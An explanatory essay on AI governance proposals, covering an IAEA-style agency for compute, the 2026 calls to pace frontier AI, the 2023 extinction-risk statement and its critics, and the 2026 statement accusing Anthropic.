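The body OpenAI proposed would have stronger powers than the IAEA, the agency it named as a model. The IAEA does not license reactors, and its safety standards are largely advisory. If it finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of its five permanent members can veto a response.

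The comparison with the IAEA works best for tracking physical materials. IAEA inspectors weigh and seal nuclear material and check it against a country's records, treating eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Advanced chips are also scarce and traceable, since one company in Taiwan makes most of them. Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the example of 6 × 10^25 operations would take about 17,000 of them 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 24 megawatts, as much as 20,000 American homes. This is why OpenAI thought tracking compute and energy could make the idea practical.

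The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained, because the model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A trillion-parameter model fits on a two-terabyte drive, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot know how many others exist. Better algorithms also let developers train models in smaller data centres, which are harder for inspectors to find.

Inspectors who have counted a developer's chips must also find out what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a model or run it for customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, that developers keep records of each training run, and that inspectors check that the two match. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear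 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with substantial preparation, the problems of verification could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. That preparation includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's secrets.

The hardest part is getting countries to consent to inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members accept inspections and get help with nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, the United States and China, which the treaty largely exempts from inspection because they are nuclear powers. Cold War arms control, in which the two strongest powers checked each other, is a closer model for that than the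 IAEA.

OpenAI's recent language is milder. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, proposed "a mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards" and asked the United States to lead. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Stanciuc reports that he asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Someone would still have to do the verification, but shared standards require much less of governments than an authority with the power to restrict deployment.

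### What OpenAI did next

Two days after the post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft, and would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. On 26 May he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk.

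OpenAI supported strict rules for superintelligence, which did not exist, while resisting the European draft, the one major law that would have covered its products. It could fairly call this consistent, because it wanted light rules for everything short of superintelligence and the draft put heavy duties on models of the GPT-4 class. It also agreed in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the strict rules would constrain OpenAI only when its own models came near the threshold for them, and by then, in May 2025, Altman was warning the Senate about prior approval.

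OpenAI followed up on its promise of technical research in July 2023 by founding a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20%.

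OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do, and he and Brockman pointed out that they had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular. Leike's complaint, however, was about the company's internal priorities, which it could set without an outside agency's approval.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

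The yearly limit on capability got little attention in 2023. The idea returned in September 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers should slow down so work on the risks could keep up. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Altman agreed and supported independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

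Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law. The most novel would limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

A waiting period is much easier to enforce than the limit OpenAI suggested in 2023, because it requires counting days rather than measuring capability. With a 90-day wait, a company could pass the work from one model to the next about four times a year, and with a 60-day wait about six times. But the rule limits only the number of steps, not their size. It also depends on somebody using the time to test the model. Otherwise the company just starts the same work later, and Altman's objection to the six-month pause applies.

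Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that day because they worried that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it was perfectly aligned. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as a measure of progress. The 2023 post lacked a scale of this kind. A perplexity threshold would still work when algorithms improve, because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the effort. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do with a virus.

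Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that it sets no absolute limit, since a company may cross any threshold once it has shown enough safeguards. Whether the proposal slows anyone down depends on who decides which safeguards are enough.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its costs are fixed, so a big laboratory can absorb them but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The exemption OpenAI proposed in 2023 would address much of this objection, provided the law sets a threshold that those businesses stay below. Amodei also supports measures that a company seeking capture would normally oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain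 liable for harm even when they have complied, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Dave Karpf's doubt is harder to answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he asked why the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow.

Sacks said in September that safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since acted on its own, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a waiting period. The wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

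## Who signed the extinction statement, and what did critics answer?

On 30 May 2023, eight days after OpenAI's post on superintelligence, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. In 22 words, the Center said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence rather than a long letter so that more people could agree with it. The Center wrote the text and sent it first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it then reached the large laboratories, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted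 the message.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others do too, so for this purpose the list of names mattered more than the wording. A researcher who worried about these risks but expected colleagues to laugh had a reason to keep quiet, and if many did the same, they would all underestimate how many others agreed with them. Hendrycks said that even people in the field imagined there were only "a handful of doomers".

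The statement gives no probability, no date, no account of how AI might kill everyone and no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't name anyone who should act. A signer could put the chance at 1% or at 50%, and could be thinking of a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help or of a system that escapes human control. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, could therefore sign alongside Altman, who had told senators two weeks earlier that the letter was framed wrongly. Because the statement is so broad, a signature doesn't show what the signer wants done, and a government could satisfy it with almost any action.

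### The names on the list

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), three other Anthropic leaders signed, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. The Center noted in its press release that the signers also included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Some signers had worked on the other two dangers named in the statement. Angela Kane, for example, had been the UN's high representative for disarmament.

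At least four signers worked at Chinese institutions: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that it was "a promising sign" that experts from other nations recognised the risk. But none of these academics ran a Chinese company that trained frontier models.

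Yann LeCun did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta, his employer. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face on the list at release. LeCun argued on Twitter that AI, unlike bombs and pathogens, is good in itself because it amplifies human intelligence. He also said that nobody had a credible blueprint for human-level AI, and that once someone did, people would find ways to make it safe. His objection to the comparison with bombs misreads the statement, which compares how much attention the dangers deserve and doesn't claim that the technologies are alike. His claim about the blueprint looks weaker now, given what AI agents did in mathematics and hacking during 2026.

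### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics most often objected that the statement distracted from harms AI was already causing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* collected reactions from that week. Emily Bender, a linguist who had written with Gebru on the risks of language models, wanted people to worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, asked why a problem had to threaten extinction to count as important.

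Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, "yes/and" rather than "either/or". The next week, the Center endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. One was to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, from copyright violations to chemical weapons. But AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, still told ABC News in July that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", as the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) records.

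Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested the objection on 10,800 people in three online experiments, run from February to June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years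 and how much it would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. All the groups in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

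One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would pass the usual 5% cut-off by luck even if all the hypotheses were false. They therefore applied a stricter test, which this result narrowly failed. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, which excludes a fall as big as the one in the second experiment.

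So reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and newspapers and legislatures can address fewer issues than a person can care about. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* cites an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, which found that the press paid too much attention to existential risk. Senators and witnesses at that month's hearing, however, hardly mentioned extinction.

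By contrast, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warnings relate to them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction also have a reason to talk about present harms.

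### Is extinction too speculative to rank with nuclear war?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the day the statement came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. COVID-19 was still spreading, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They thought most signers believed that runaway AI would first require an unforeseeable scientific advance. Meanwhile, a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same kinds of harm much sooner. This last point concerns which cause of extinction to work on first, since the statement also covers misuse.

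Hendrycks, by contrast, had said it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which came out with the statement, he pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The philosopher Huw Price later wrote *Big bang, low bar* in response to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this reasoning, a critic who says only that extinction is unlikely has not yet given a reason to put it aside.

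Price's rule still requires some idea of how likely the disaster is, and Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor criticized that step in a 2024 essay. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no theory for calculating the chance that it will, so Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the available estimates are guesses, too unreliable to guide policy. Nuclear war shares part of this problem, because two nuclear powers have never fought one and its frequency can't be calculated from past cases. But physicists know what a warhead does to a city, while nobody in 2023 could describe in similar detail what a superintelligence would do.

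In January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published the largest survey of AI researchers from that period, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen and should therefore be less likely. This inconsistency shows that the estimates were imprecise. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%, which supports Hendrycks's claim that the worry extended well beyond a handful of people.

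The public was also worried. The Center cited a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans about the extinction statement itself in the first days of June and estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported a Yale survey of 119 chief executives, in which 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

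In April 2023, 46% of Americans polled by YouGov said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In mid-2025, 43% said so. These figures suggest that the statement neither started the worry nor increased it. Both polls predate the agent attacks and the calls for a slowdown in 2026, which may have changed opinion since.

### What governments did next

In its June newsletter, the Center for AI Safety claimed some influence. It reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had shared the statement and written, "The government is looking very carefully at this." It also pointed to a change at the White House, where the press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months before, but a new federal research plan called for work on the "existential risk" of AGI.

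The dates do not fit the second claim, because both governments had begun to change their language about a week before the statement appeared. The White House plan came out on 23 May. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and his office then listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Lazar and colleagues, writing on the day the statement was released, already mentioned both the plan and the talk of extinction risk at 10 Downing Street.

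The evidence that the statement affected Sunak's later words is stronger. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 26 October, days before it opened at Bletchley Park, he gave a speech in which he read out the whole one-sentence statement and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts. He also announced a government institute to test advanced models, but told people not to lose sleep over the danger. The speech shows that he found the statement useful in making his case, but he might have held the summit anyway, since he was already talking to the same companies about the same risk in May.

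At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The declaration did not mention extinction. Three months later, a House of Lords committee called fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### A warning from the people building it

Two other objections concerned the signers' sincerity. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helped Altman's marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his point and added one from the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the companies' calls for regulation.

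The marketing theory might explain why a company would welcome the statement, but not why several hundred other people signed it. Most of the academics on the list had nothing to sell, and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. The Center's funding was less mysterious than Kantrowitz thought, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had published a grant to it of about $5 million in 2022. But there was some basis for suspecting a link to industry, since Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, signed the statement and had also invested in Anthropic.

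Merchant also objected that if Google and OpenAI honestly believed in the threat, "they could stop building it today." Lazar and colleagues made the same demand, but only of signers who thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They argued that those signers should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

The usual reply is that if one company stopped alone, its competitors would carry on and it would lose its say over how they build the technology. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how the company's presence affects the chance of catastrophe. If a company believes the chance is 10% if it leaves the field and 8% if it stays and works carefully, it should stay. If its presence makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 12%, it should leave. Outsiders cannot check these estimates, and the company stands to earn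 a great deal of money if it stays. In Time magazine, Katja Grace compared AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. She argued that even a selfish person should walk slowly, because a runner who breaks the ice drowns too.

### From a warning to a ban, and to an accusation

The two later statements are much more specific about what should happen. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Because the ban would end when these conditions were met, not on a set date, it avoids Altman's objection to the six-month pause. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 statement, but the company heads Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the vaguer 2023 one, did not. *What open letters have been written about AI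 safety?* compares the 2025 wording with that of the earlier appeals.

The Center for AI Safety published a second statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Critics in 2023 had suspected the Center of helping AI companies with their marketing. The Center was now accusing Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed its first statement, of using safety as marketing.

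By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Some, such as Krueger, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the lawyer Laurence Tribe, had also signed in 2023. Others had attacked the first statement, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who had summed it up as a proposal to keep building AI while trying to make it less likely to kill everyone. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quoted Hendrycks as saying that the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything". They can agree that one company is behaving badly without agreeing on what any company should do, so the breadth of the list is again little evidence of agreement on policy.

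Constantin also summarises the Center's specific charges. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and the Center says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Responding to safety critics in general, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and the others have to compete on safety. Dropping the promise weakens that answer, because a company that will pause only if its rivals do is no longer leading them. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model supports the answer. Hendrycks has a conflict of interest too, because he has advised Anthropic's rival xAI for a token salary.

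The Center acknowledges on the statement's website that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it singles out Anthropic because no other company presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its word. However, it also means a developer can avoid this kind of criticism by warning less, and the Center's aim in 2023 was to get developers to speak up.
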